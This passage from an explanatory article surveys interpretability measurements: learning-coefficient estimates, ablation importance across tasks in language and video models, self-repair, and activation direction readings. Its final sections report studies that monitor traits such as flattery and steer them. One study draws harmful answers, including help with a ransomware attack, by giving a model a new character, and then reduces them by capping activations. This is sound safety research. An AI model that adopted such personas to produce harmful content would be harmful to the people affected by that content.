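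Half of the clusters matched features that researchers had extracted from a larger Pythia model with sparse autoencoders, which find candidate features in a model's activations. The clusters also persisted when Gordon and colleagues measured the same tokens in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

Their theory suggests why one number per head would not be enough. They describe the training text as a mixture of patterns, each of which makes certain tokens likely after certain contexts. A head's response to a token is then, apart from a constant, a sum with one term for each pattern:

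(how far the pattern accounts for this token) × (how strongly the head responds to the pattern)

If a single pattern dominated, one number per head would be enough to describe the table. Hundreds of distinct clusters suggest that many patterns matter once the uniform one is removed, so a head would need a separate number for each independent response. The clusters are groups of tokens, so they describe what the model distinguishes in text and only indirectly what any one head does.

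### The ideal learner and the trained network

As a commenter on Wentworth's gas argument pointed out, singular learning theory describes an idealised learner, and neural networks don't learn that way. This learner is Bayesian: it gives more credence to settings of the weights that fit the data better, and after *n* examples it favours regions in which

n × loss + λ log n

is low. With a million examples, log *n* is about 13.8, so a region whose coefficient is lower by 10 can make up for a total loss that is higher by 138. The learner therefore has a built-in preference for low coefficients. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains real networks, never compares regions in this way.

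One reply is that the estimator doesn't depend on the ideal learner. Baker and colleagues explain that sampling from every possible setting of the weights would be infeasible. The estimator instead pulls the sampled weights back toward the trained network, so it measures only the region around it. The shape of the loss around a network is a property of that network, however it was trained. A second, practical reply is that the estimates sorted heads into types that ablations and attention patterns confirmed.

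These replies support using the coefficient as a measurement, but not the stronger claim that the data and the network's design alone determine its value for each component. If the outcome of gradient descent depends on its path, two training runs on the same data could produce heads with different coefficients.

The first reply also relies on the shaking staying close to the trained network. Ji and colleagues checked this in Pythia-1B and found that it didn't stay close. With the settings they had used for a large survey of components, shaking the whole model raised its loss on closing brackets from 1.38 to 10.56. Guessing evenly among all 50,304 tokens in its vocabulary would give a loss of 10.83, so the shaking had effectively destroyed the network whose surroundings the estimator was supposed to measure.

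The default settings of the standard software did less damage, but they still moved the weights by about three times their typical size. None of the 48 runs ended close enough to the original model to preserve its predictions. At the smaller of two step sizes, the shaking also trained the model slightly on the test brackets, so its loss fell and nearly all the estimated coefficients were negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient. A pull strong enough to keep the weights nearby overwhelmed the effect of the loss, leaving only random noise around the starting point. These tests don't show that the estimates for much smaller models had the same problem, but anyone scaling the method up would need to check for it.

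Ji and colleagues therefore stopped using the wandering sampler for their main measurements. Instead, they drew random changes to a component's weights and kept only those that left the model's predictions almost unchanged. They also measured loss relative to the trained model's own predictions. The theory assumes that the network is exactly at a minimum of the loss, which usually isn't true partway through training but is always true when loss is measured this way. However, the number then describes how tightly the weights fix the model's current predictions, and those predictions may be wrong.

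Within this small region, the loss rose almost exactly with the square of the change in the weights. For the smaller changes, the average loss was within 0.04% of what curvature alone predicts. Curvature here means how steeply the loss rises, added up over all the directions in a component's weights, and statisticians used it long before singular learning theory. The estimated learning coefficients ranked the components almost exactly as curvature did, with a rank correlation of 0.997. Singular learning theory is distinctive because it handles directions in which the loss doesn't rise with the square of the change, but at this scale those directions made almost no difference.

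### A billion-parameter model and a known circuit

Ji and colleagues compared their measurement of each component's learning coefficient with what that component does in Pythia-1B. The model has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 components. Its developers published 154 copies saved during training, so the researchers could track every component throughout training.

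The task was to close nested brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the only correct closing bracket is ")". At the end of training, the model was mediocre at this. Its top prediction was the right closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal too. When Ji and colleagues considered only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

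They chose the task because the correct method is known exactly. A program keeps a list of open brackets, adds each new opening bracket, removes the latest one at each closing bracket, and uses the last item to decide which bracket must close next. They used ablations and related methods, but no learning coefficients, to identify 26 components that carry out these steps. When they removed the directions in the residual stream that represent the list, accuracy on a separate set of strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

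They then tested whether a component's curvature rises when its importance rises. They measured importance by replacing the component's output with zeros and recording how much the model's predictions changed. For each component, they correlated changes in curvature between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in importance, controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The correlation was positive for 97% of the components, with a median of 0.51 across all of them.

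But much of this agreement came from trends that the whole model shared. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's importance with the median importance of all 144 components, the correlation was 0.50, so a component's curvature tracked the median almost as well as it tracked that component's own importance. The correlation fell to 0.26 when they used the importance of another component chosen at random, so curvature does contain some information about the particular component. When they compared the levels of curvature and importance at each checkpoint, rather than their changes, the correlation was only 0.15.

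One reason is that a component's curvature depends heavily on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that combined a component's weights from one checkpoint with other weights from the next, which let them split each change in curvature by source. On average, 21% of the change came from the component's own weights and 35% from earlier parts of the network, which determine what the component receives. The remaining 44% came mostly from later parts, which determine how its output is used. A head's curvature can change a great deal even when its own weights barely change.

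Lowering the temperature, which makes the shaking gentler, brings the estimate closer to a count of constrained directions and so to the learning coefficient proper. This count was more specific to each component. Its changes had a correlation of 0.40 with the component's own importance and only 0.13 with the median. But the correlation with the component's own importance was only 0.09 for the 26 components in the bracket circuit, where prediction mattered most, compared with 0.47 for the 118 outside it.

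The components in the circuit became more important mainly by acting more strongly along directions that already mattered, which a count doesn't measure. Likewise, the importance of the component with the factor *s* grows with *s* while its coefficient stays at 1/2. The count also never converged. Each time Ji and colleagues lowered the temperature tenfold, it grew about fourfold over much of the range, so its size depended on the temperature at which they stopped.

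A simpler measurement did far better. Ji and colleagues scaled a component's output up and down by a fraction of a percent and measured how sharply the model's predictions responded. Across training, this measurement had a correlation of 0.98 with the effect of removing the component, and it was specific to the component. Once they accounted for it, curvature added almost nothing. The result is less impressive as a prediction than it sounds, because scaling the output slightly is a small version of removing the component, and both were tested on the same text. It shows that a component's effect grows in a regular way as its output shrinks towards zero, but not that the number would carry over to other text.

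### Groups of heads and ordinary text

The eight heads in the model's first layer were highly redundant for part of training. Ji and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred the correct closing bracket to a wrong one, as a difference in logits. At step 32,000, this margin was 3.55. Removing all eight heads lowered it by 2.80, but the effects of removing each head alone added up to only 0.08. By the end of training, the margin was practically the same, but the joint effect had fallen to 1.56 and the individual effects added up to 1.33. The heads had become less redundant without any visible change in the model's performance.

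Changes in the heads' combined curvature correlated with changes in the sum of their individual effects (0.71) but hardly at all with changes in their joint effect (0.03). At the end of training, the estimated coefficient for the eight heads together was 3.90, about 6% below the sum of the separate estimates, 4.14. The theory predicts a shortfall whenever components share constraints, as *u* and *v* did in the first example. But ablating the heads together did more damage than the individual ablations combined.

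Ji and colleagues also derived a measure of how much two components interact. Ablating two components together can have an effect that the separate ablations don't explain. Over training, the measure's correlation with this unexplained effect was roughly 0.15 for 43 pairs connected with the circuit and about 0.05 for other pairs. Even with a much stronger correlation, this approach would need a number for each of the 10,296 pairs of components.

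Most users of an interpretability tool would have only the finished model and would want to know which components matter most. At the final checkpoint, ranking the 144 components by estimated learning coefficient gave roughly the same order as ranking them by ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.64. A correlation of that size typically means that the two rankings agree on the order of about three in four pairs of components. The correlation was higher among the 16 MLP blocks (0.80) than among the 128 heads (0.51).

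On brackets in ordinary text, however, the correlation fell to 0.16, little better than chance. Among the heads alone it was −0.18. This test had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, and Ji and colleagues had identified the circuit only on artificial strings. At least part of the circuit matters in ordinary text too, since removing the directions that represent the list of open brackets lowered accuracy there from 83.6% to 58.2%. The coefficients and the ablation effects came from the same 177 brackets, so a change of text between the two measurements can't explain the poor match.

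The result also depends on how the noise added to the weights is scaled. In the main measurements, Ji and colleagues scaled it to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. When they instead gave every weight the same absolute amount of noise, the correlation with ablation rose to 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on ordinary text, but the theory doesn't favour either choice. The two versions also ordered the components differently, with a rank correlation between them of 0.72 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on ordinary text, which is a reason to doubt the measurement. Doubling or halving the amount of noise left the order almost unchanged, though doubling it made the estimates about four times larger.

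The results for the two kinds of text differed partly because the components' effects differed. The rankings of components by ablation on the artificial strings and on ordinary text had a correlation of 0.67. Someone who knew exactly how much each component mattered for artificial brackets would still often have been wrong about which of two components mattered more in ordinary writing.

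## Does a component have the same effect in every task?

If a component's effects differ between artificial and ordinary brackets, we might expect them to differ even more between, say, arithmetic and science questions. Researchers can check this without settling what the right number is. They measure how much each component matters in one task, then test whether that predicts the damage from removing it in another.

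### The same parts turn up in different tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares six tasks in five language models with 2.6 to 4 billion weights. Five of the tasks are adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", answering questions about the colours of objects in a passage, answering easy science questions from school exams, and answering hard ones. In the sixth, indirect object identification, the model is given a sentence that mentions Bilbo and Frodo and stops just before naming the person Bilbo gives something to. The model should complete it with "Frodo".

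The researchers scored every attention head and MLP block on 1,000 prompts per task. A task's circuit consisted of the components that scored in the top 10% on at least half of its prompts. Their main scoring method, EAP-IG, is a form of attribution patching between each prompt and an altered one with a different answer. A gradient measured at a single point can be misleading, so EAP-IG averages the gradient over five points between the two prompts.

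The circuits were stable within a task. In the median case, 88.6% of the components that scored highly on a prompt belonged to the task's circuit, so a component that mattered for one sum usually mattered for others. The circuits were also similar across tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing the circuit for a different task. Removing a task's circuit did lower accuracy more than removing the same number of random heads and blocks, by an extra 56% of the model's original accuracy.

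These results are roughly what we would see if each component had a single importance that applied everywhere, but MLP blocks account for most of the overlap between circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, and nearly all of the 24 components in its top 10% were MLP blocks. Removing a circuit therefore took out most of the model's MLP blocks, which would probably ruin its performance on any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads. One attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern in language models, and the other two attended to whichever words mattered for the task.

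Differences in size may therefore explain much of the agreement between tasks. An MLP block has far more weights than a head, so a number that only separated blocks from heads would predict a good deal. A fairer test would compare components of the same kind.

### Heads ranked on one task and removed on others

Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, ranked only attention heads, using four transformers that process video and have 384 heads each. Removing one head at a time often changes accuracy too little to measure, so they removed a random quarter of the heads in each of 3,000 trials. After each removal, they trained a simple classifier on the model's output, so the accuracy reflected how much useful information was left. A head's importance was the average loss of accuracy over the trials in which it was missing.

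They ranked the heads on one task, recognising actions such as throwing and folding. They then removed the top quarter and measured accuracy on that task and three others: recognising which musical instrument appears in a clip, telling whether something moves left or right, and telling whether an action succeeds. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Actions | Instruments | Direction | Success |
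|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | −34.3 | −30.6 | −31.1 | −19.3 |
| V-JEPA 2 | −27.9 | −26.6 | −20.7 | −16.1 |
| VideoMAE | −25.7 | −51.6 | −10.0 | −11.8 |
| VideoMAE V2 | −23.9 | −11.1 | −8.9 | −6.1 |

The ranking clearly carried over to the three tasks that were not used to produce it. Removing the lowest-ranked quarter instead did no harm in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and often raised accuracy.

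The results are weaker for individual heads. Yang and colleagues also ranked the heads on the instruments task and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.61 in V-JEPA, 0.43 in VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2, and only 0.17 in VideoMAE V2. With correlations in that range, two rankings typically agree on which of two heads matters more 56% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because each head's score came from about 750 trials in which 95 other heads were also missing.

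A ranking this unreliable for single heads can still work for a quarter of them at once, because many of the errors cancel. The top quarters of the two rankings shared between 34 and 57 of their 96 heads, compared with the 24 expected by chance.

### From English sentences to strings of bits

In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) looked for carry-over between much less similar tasks, using 192 heads from six neighbouring layers of the language model Gemma 4 31B. Bektursun scored how strongly each head attended to other occurrences of the current word in 95 English sentences. For a second measurement, Bektursun kept the layers' weights fixed and trained only a small input and output stage around them, so that the system could handle strings of bits. The system's tasks were copying a string, recalling an item from a cue, adding binary numbers and applying a simple rule that updates a row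 of cells. Bektursun then removed the heads one at a time.

Five heads ranked first or second in importance on at least one of the bit tasks. Four of them were also among the 38 heads that scored highest on the English sentences. Even after allowing for the choice of measure and cut-off, shuffling the scores at random produced a match this good only 1.3% of the time. One of the four also mattered when layer 26 alone controlled a simulated robot arm. Removing it cut the success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%, while removing a low-scoring head from the same layer cut it to 46.7%. The contrast was smaller over five training runs, where removing the high-scoring head did about 1.8 times as much damage on average as removing the low-scoring one.

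But within layer 26, heads with higher English scores tended to matter less for the robot arm (a rank correlation of −0.37 across all 32 heads). The score helped to find a few important heads among 192, but it was misleading for comparing heads within that layer.

### Some jobs recur more than others

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. After eight film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", a model will usually label a ninth. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) divides this ability into task recognition, which is identifying which words are possible labels, and task learning, which is working out which label fits the new review.

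They identified recognition heads and learning heads by comparing each head's output with the directions in the residual stream that raise the labels' logits. A recognition head pushes towards the labels as a group, while a learning head pushes towards the correct label and away from the others. They then separately removed the top 3% of each kind in Llama 3 8B. Removing the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced the share of valid labels by only about 10%.

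The recognition heads were more consistent across seven datasets than the learning heads, with more overlap between the top heads for different datasets and more similar full rankings. This makes sense because a model has to recognise the labels in every task, whereas judging the mood of a review and identifying the topic of a question require different knowledge. How general a head looks depends partly on which tasks researchers compare. All seven datasets involved choosing from a short list of labels, which would make a head that helps to recognise labels look more general.

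Even the recognition heads were less general than this suggests. When Yang, Cho and Inoue replaced the two labels in the examples with arbitrary ones, such as 0 and 1, removing these heads did much less damage, although the reviews and the way of sorting them stayed the same. A fixed importance number for these heads would therefore have been wrong once the labels changed.

### Specialised neurons and heads

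Even if an MLP block matters for every task, the neurons inside it might matter for different tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its tests on individual neurons, which number between about 230,000 and 350,000 per model. Removing a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's, compared with 0.7 points for circuits of heads and blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy by 100% on addition and by 55% to 72% on the three multiple-choice tasks. Removing other tasks' neuron circuits lowered accuracy on these four tasks by only 26% to 31%.

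However, few of the neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. In the median case, only 3.9% of the neurons that scored highly on a prompt belonged to the task's circuit. Giving each neuron one score for its importance to addition would therefore miss most of the neurons that matter for any particular sum. In Gemma 2 2B, features from sparse autoencoders were about as specialised as neurons and recurred only slightly more often.

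Some attention heads are specialised too. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, searched three models with 7 to 8 billion weights for heads whose removal harms performance on one kind of prompt more than on the rest. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates, clock times and plain facts. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt type, removing a set of up to five heads did clearly selective damage. In a Qwen model, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to clock-time questions by 1.875, enough to cut a probability of 50% to about 8%. The largest drop for any other kind of prompt was 0.486, which would cut 50% to about 31%.

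This result is consistent with the finding that circuits of heads and blocks are unspecialised, because a network can have both many components that tasks share and a few specialised ones. EAP-IG selects the components that matter most for a task, whether or not they matter for others, while Quirke looked for selective heads and found some.

The selective sets of heads rule out a strict one-number law, in which every effect is a component's number multiplied by a task's sensitivity. Under that law, if one set does more damage on clock times than on digits, every set must do the same. But the 13 selective sets are spread over three models, so at least one model contains several sets that damage different kinds of prompt most. The sets could still rank in the same order on both kinds of prompt, but we could not predict the sizes of the effects from one number each.

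### Different instruments, different rankings

How important a component appears to be in a given task also depends on how researchers measure it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* scored the same components with a second method, relevance patching (RelP), which calculates the gradient through a modified copy of the model that treats attention patterns and normalization as fixed. On the same prompts, the scores from EAP-IG and RelP had a mean rank correlation of 0.36, so the two methods would typically agree about which of two components matters more only about 62% of the time.

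For a given task, 23% of the components that appeared in either method's circuit appeared in both. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had 56% in common. Changing the scoring method therefore changed the list of important components more than changing the task did.

These attribution scores fail the standard Regnault used to reject mercury thermometers, which was that two instruments should agree about the same object. Ablation methods agreed more closely, since replacing a circuit's outputs with averages caused almost the same pattern of damage as replacing them with zeros, with a correlation of 0.97 between the drops in accuracy. EAP-IG predicted ablation damage better than RelP did. Removing a RelP circuit lowered the model's accuracy by only 11% more than removing random components did, compared with 56% more for an EAP-IG circuit.

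But replacing an output with zeros or an average removes information. Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared removing information with putting in the wrong information in *Beyond Importance*. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, they replaced the first MLP block's output at the last token of the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with its output on a prompt about the Cologne Carnival. The correct answer, "Yahoo", fell from first place to 95th.

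To compare the two interventions, they used the gap *Y* between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one. For each component they calculated

sensitivity = average of (Y before − Y after)² / (2 × variance of Y)

first with outputs swapped in from similar prompts and then with zeros. On factual questions, the first MLP block had a sensitivity of about 0.18 to swaps and 0.08 to zeros, so wrong information did over twice as much harm as none. Swapping ranked it first among 24 components, where a component was either an MLP block or all of a layer's heads together. Zero ablation ranked it ninth, direct logit attribution eleventh and a gradient method thirteenth.

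On indirect object identification, the difference reversed. Zeroing the first MLP block now did more harm than swapping its output, and the heads in one later layer became the most sensitive to swaps. The block therefore seems to contribute prompt-specific information in one task and more general support in the other.

Guo and colleagues also found that, on factual questions, the block mostly contributes information about which relation the prompt asks about, such as who owns what. Swapping outputs between prompts with different subjects but the same relation reduced the sensitivity from 0.214 to 0.081, while keeping the subject and changing the relation reduced it only to 0.172. For the later layer's heads, keeping the subject fixed reduced the sensitivity more than keeping the relation fixed.

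They then kept only the two components that swapping ranked highest and zeroed the other 22. The model kept 70.0% accuracy on factual questions, compared with 57.4% when they kept the top two from zero ablation. Swapping was better for choosing which components to keep, but its ranking was no more general than zero ablation's. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most important component for factual questions was the first layer's attention heads, not that layer's MLP block.

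### The same facts with a different instruction

Two tasks usually differ in many ways, including vocabulary and answer format. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) changed only the instruction, keeping the facts and the answer format the same. Their prompts list which arrows are present among three points, A, B and C. With one instruction, the task is to decide whether arrows run from A to B and from B to C, making a path. With another, it is to decide whether an arrow runs directly from A to C.

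The experiment used four sites in each of five models: three attention heads, H1, H2 and H3, numbered from earliest to latest, and one later point in the residual stream. It measured a head's influence on a later site by pushing the head's output a fixed distance in one direction, then in the opposite direction, and recording how the later site responded.

In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the question from the path to the direct arrow moved H1's influence on H2 from −0.0145 to nearly zero (0.00101). The same change raised H1's influence on H3 from 0.0107 to 0.0238 and lowered its influence on the residual stream from 0.0446 to 0.0346. If H1 had one fixed strength that each task only scaled up or down, all three influences would have changed by the same factor.

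Mohapatra and Bassett also measured importance, by replacing each site's output with its average and recording how much the correct answer's lead over the alternative fell. They treated the four results for each instruction as a vector and measured the angle between the two vectors. An angle of zero would mean the two sets of effects were exactly proportional, as a one-number law requires. In all four models they compared, the angle was smaller for importance than for influence, by 30 degrees in Gemma-2-9B and by less than one degree in Falcon-H1-7B.

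The residual stream accounted for between 97.8% and 99.95% of the squared length of the importance arrows, so the angle between them can be small even when the importance of other sites changes considerably. Suppose two heads have importances of 1 and 2 in one task and 2 and 1 in the other. The angle between the arrows is 37 degrees. If we add a third site with an importance of 100 in both tasks, the angle shrinks to less than one degree, although the two heads have still swapped importances. When Mohapatra and Bassett compared only the three heads, the importance angle was larger than the influence angle in Gemma-2-9B and Falcon-H1-7B.

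They next changed the task without changing the prompt. Each prompt told the model to read either fact 1 or fact 2 from a numbered list. They calculated the average difference between the model's early activations under the two instructions, then added it when a prompt asked for fact 1 and subtracted it when a prompt asked for fact 2. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B each switched to answering about the other fact on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Heads H2 and H3 also switched to responding to the other fact. When the prompt asked Gemma for fact 1, the edit raised the share of H3's response that depended on fact 2 by 97 percentage points. So what a head responds to depends on the state that earlier layers produce, and the written instruction matters only through that state.

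However, neither head was very important for the answer. Restoring the original output of H2 or H3 while keeping the edit in place reversed less than 2% of the shift towards the new answer. A table of importance scores would have listed both heads as minor, without showing that what they responded to had changed almost completely.

Mohapatra and Bassett also tested how well they could predict H3's response to a change in H2. For each prompt, they pushed H2 in a few directions and fitted a linear rule for how H3 responds, once with the edit and once without it. They then replaced H2's output with its output on a prompt in which one fact was different, and used the rules to predict the change in H3. In Gemma, the rule that matched the model's current state, edited or unedited, had 53.6% less squared error than the average of the two rules. In Qwen, it had only 5.0% less, so ignoring the task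 would have made the predictions only slightly worse.

The large improvement in Gemma shows that the internal state can matter a great deal. But both rules came from the same prompt they were used to predict, so the experiment doesn't show whether either would work on a new prompt, which Mohapatra and Bassett describe as the central open question.

A component's effect also depends on the state of the later layers. The researchers asked versions of Gemma and Qwen trained further on such puzzles whether two arrows were both present. They made the same change to H2, corresponding to one arrow appearing, with and without the other arrow present. The change could affect the right answer only when the other arrow was present. H3's squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, with the other arrow present as without it.

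### Moving a head's output to another prompt

If a head has a fixed job, such as signalling that the network should add, we might expect its output to have the same effect when copied into a different prompt. Quirke tested this with some of the specialised heads. The most important of the five clock-time heads in the Qwen model looked like a good candidate. A simple classifier could read information about the task from the selected heads' activations, and restoring this head's output on the question's tokens repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing it.

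Quirke then copied the head's output from a question about adding times into one about subtracting them, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. In a control where the two prompts asked for the same operation, the rise was 1.338. The copied output carried something general about the prompt, but there was no sign that it carried the instruction to add.

Quirke ran this test on other heads that had passed the earlier ones, and none of them transferred an operation cleanly. But the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and type of calculation, and Quirke doesn't claim that no transferable head exists. The method did work with a vector already known to convey a task, raising success in a Qwen model from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. When the prompt explicitly asked for something else, success stayed at zero. So a head's output might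 contain an instruction but fail to override the one in the prompt.

### When other components make up for the loss

An ablation score also depends on how the rest of the network reacts. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, later layers partly compensated. They called this the hydra effect, and researchers also call it self-repair.

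Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit for "Paris", and a later head adds 1. If ablating the earlier head makes the later one add 3 instead, the logit falls by only 1. In another prompt, the later head may be unable to retrieve the answer, so the logit falls by the full 3. The earlier head adds 3 in both prompts, but its ablation score is three times as high in the second.

Self-repair differs from ordinary redundancy, in which neither head changes when the other is removed. Both make a single head's ablation score low, so researchers can distinguish them only by checking whether the later components' outputs change after the removal.

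The Gemma 4 experiments give an example of redundancy. In one trained version of the system, removing a single head raised the error rate on recalling an item from a cue by 9.7 percentage points. Bektursun later tested a retrained version, removing that head together with the other three that had matched, and the error rate rose only from 5% to 7%. The language model's weights were the same in both versions, and only the small stages around them had changed. After retraining, the system evidently used other heads for the same job. But on the other three tasks, removing the four heads raised the error rate from 22–27% to 43–47%, close to the 50% that guessing would give.

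In the video transformers, a head's importance depended on the MLP block that processes its output. When Yang, Liu and Nie switched off that block in six layers of V-JEPA, one layer at a time, some of the layer's heads moved far up or down the importance ranking. They also removed the more important half of the model's heads and retrained only the MLP blocks. Accuracy partly recovered, so the remaining heads had been producing useful information that the original blocks did not fully use.

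Ranking heads one at a time also missed their effect as a group. Removing the quarter of V-JEPA's heads that ranked highest lowered its accuracy at recognising actions by 34.3 points. Removing the quarter that attended over the shortest distances within the picture lowered it by 43.6 points, although many of those heads ranked low individually. Each short-range head combines information from neighbouring patches, and a series of them over many layers can carry that information across the whole picture. The network can manage without a few of these heads, but not without all of them.

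Yang, Liu and Nie then gave these short-range heads fixed attention patterns, the same for every video, and recovered 56% of the lost accuracy. Doing the same for the heads with the highest individual importance recovered only 27%. The individually most important heads therefore depend most on the input, which makes them harder to describe with a fixed number.

### How much a general importance number would say

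A single number can weakly predict a component's importance across tasks, because components that matter a lot in one task are more likely than others to matter in another. This holds for both language and video models. Such a number could help someone decide what to delete to make a network smaller. In the video models, a ranking from one task identified a quarter of the heads that could be removed with almost no loss of performance on three other tasks.

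It is far less reliable for a single head, which is what Wentworth's tool would have to describe. Even in V-JEPA, where the rankings agreed best, the more important of two heads on one task would typically also be the more important on the other about 72% of the time. More trials would remove some of the noise, and averaging over more tasks would improve the overall ranking, but neither would help with a head that matters for clock times and hardly at all for digits, or with one that loses most of its importance when the labels change.

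Importance also leaves out most of what we want to know about a component. It can't show that the first MLP block of GPT-2 small supplies information about the relation in a factual question, or that H3 in Gemma-2-9B has switched from one fact to another. In Gemma, the error in predicting H3's response fell by more than half when the prediction took into account which task the model's internal state corresponded to. The weights were the same in both states, so that information could only come from the activations on the prompt.

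## Can a number read while the model runs predict its behaviour?

Unlike a fixed score, a direction reading comes from the model's activations on each new input, so it changes with the model's state.

### How a direction reading works

Researchers start with two groups of answers that differ in one respect, such as flattering answers and plain ones. They record the model's activations on both groups at one layer, usually from the residual stream, and average the activations within each group. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction.

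Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two. If flattering answers average (4, 5) and plain ones average (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by that length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). To read a new activation, researchers take its dot product with the direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. An activation of (3, 2) has a reading of

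0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4

The average reading is 1.4 for plain answers and 6.4 for flattering ones, so the new answer's reading of 3.4 is a little below the midpoint of 3.9. An activation of (1, 3.5) also gives a reading of 3.4, because differences at right angles to the direction don't change the reading.

Researchers can instead train a linear probe by having a computer search for the weights that best separate the two groups. The reading is then a dot product with those weights. Braun (2026) explains in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that the difference of averages depends only on the centres of the groups, while a probe also accounts for how they spread out. If the second number in the example varied widely within each group and the first hardly varied, a probe would rely almost entirely on the first.

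Researchers can also add the direction to the activations while the model runs, which they call steering. Adding half the difference, (1.5, 2), turns (3, 2) into (4.5, 4) and raises the reading to 5.9. Adding the direction always raises the reading, but only an experiment can show whether it also makes the answers more flattering. A reading might correlate with flattery without influencing it, and either the correlation or the influence might disappear on a new kind of prompt.

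### Persona vectors and the assistant's character

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can use the difference of averages to find a trait's vector from a plain-language description. Developers can then monitor the trait, or subtract the vector to suppress it if further training has introduced it by accident.

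*Neural Transparency* (2025) tested whether the readings reflect how strong a trait is. A language model wrote system prompts (instructions given before a conversation) that expressed each trait at five levels. The readings rose roughly linearly with the level. However, the test compared the readings with the prompts, not with the answers the model then gave.

*PERSONA* (2026) tested steering with ten directions, one for each end of five personality traits. Stronger steering made the answers show more of the trait, until the scores levelled off. Scores from evaluator models from three organisations showed the same pattern. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard method failed to extract a direction for some traits, although a direction from a related version of the model could work instead. It also found that some pairs of directions interfered with each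 other. The paper therefore recommends thinking of traits as a map rather than a set of sliders.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the main difference among the characters a model can play. They told three language models to play 275 roles and generated 1,200 answers for each role, discarding those in which the model did not play the role. They defined an axis by subtracting the average activation across the roles from the average for the model's ordinary assistant character. Consultants and analysts lie near the assistant end of this axis, and ghosts and hermits near the other.

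In simulated conversations, the readings stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing. They moved away when the user described emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reading, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reading had moved since the previous answer.

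To test whether the reading predicts behaviour, Lu and colleagues had the model answer a harmless question in character and took the reading from its answer. They then made a harmful request, such as asking how to carry out a ransomware attack. They used 2,750 of these opening exchanges and 440 harmful requests. Openings with readings further from the assistant end tended to lead to more harmful answers, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52, so the reading accounted for only 15% to 27% of the variation. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

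However, harmful answers were very rare at the assistant end, so a reading near that end predicts a harmless answer much more reliably than a distant reading predicts a harmful one. Wentworth asked for a number that predicts some of what happens, almost without exception. This one-sided rule comes closer to that than the moderate correlation suggests, but it would still have to hold for other kinds of harmful request.

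Lu and colleagues also showed that the axis influences behaviour. They set a minimum reading and, whenever the reading fell below it, added just enough of the direction to restore the minimum. If the minimum in the earlier example were 5, they would raise a reading of 3.4 by 1.6. They did this in 8 of the 64 layers of one model and 16 of the 80 layers of another. The intervention cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts designed to draw them out by giving the model a new character, and it did not lower performance on four tests of ability. They chose the settings by trying many on these same evaluations, so the benefit may be smaller on new prompts.

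### Emotion directions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, because those could distort the readings. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

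The readings depend on more than emotional vocabulary. When a user said they had taken a painkiller and felt great, the reading for "terrified" was higher for a dose of 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000, with the rest of the message unchanged.

Sofroniew and colleagues measured both correlation and causal effect. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, such as formatting data or helping to defraud elderly people, and calculated how strongly it preferred each of the 64 activities. An activity's reading for "blissful" had a correlation of 0.71 with this preference, and its reading for "hostile" had one of −0.74. The researchers then steered with 35 of the emotion directions while the model processed half of the activities. The more strongly an emotion's reading had correlated with preference, the more steering with that emotion changed the preferences, and in the expected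 direction. This relationship had a correlation of 0.85 across the 35 emotions, so the readings predicted the effects of steering fairly well.

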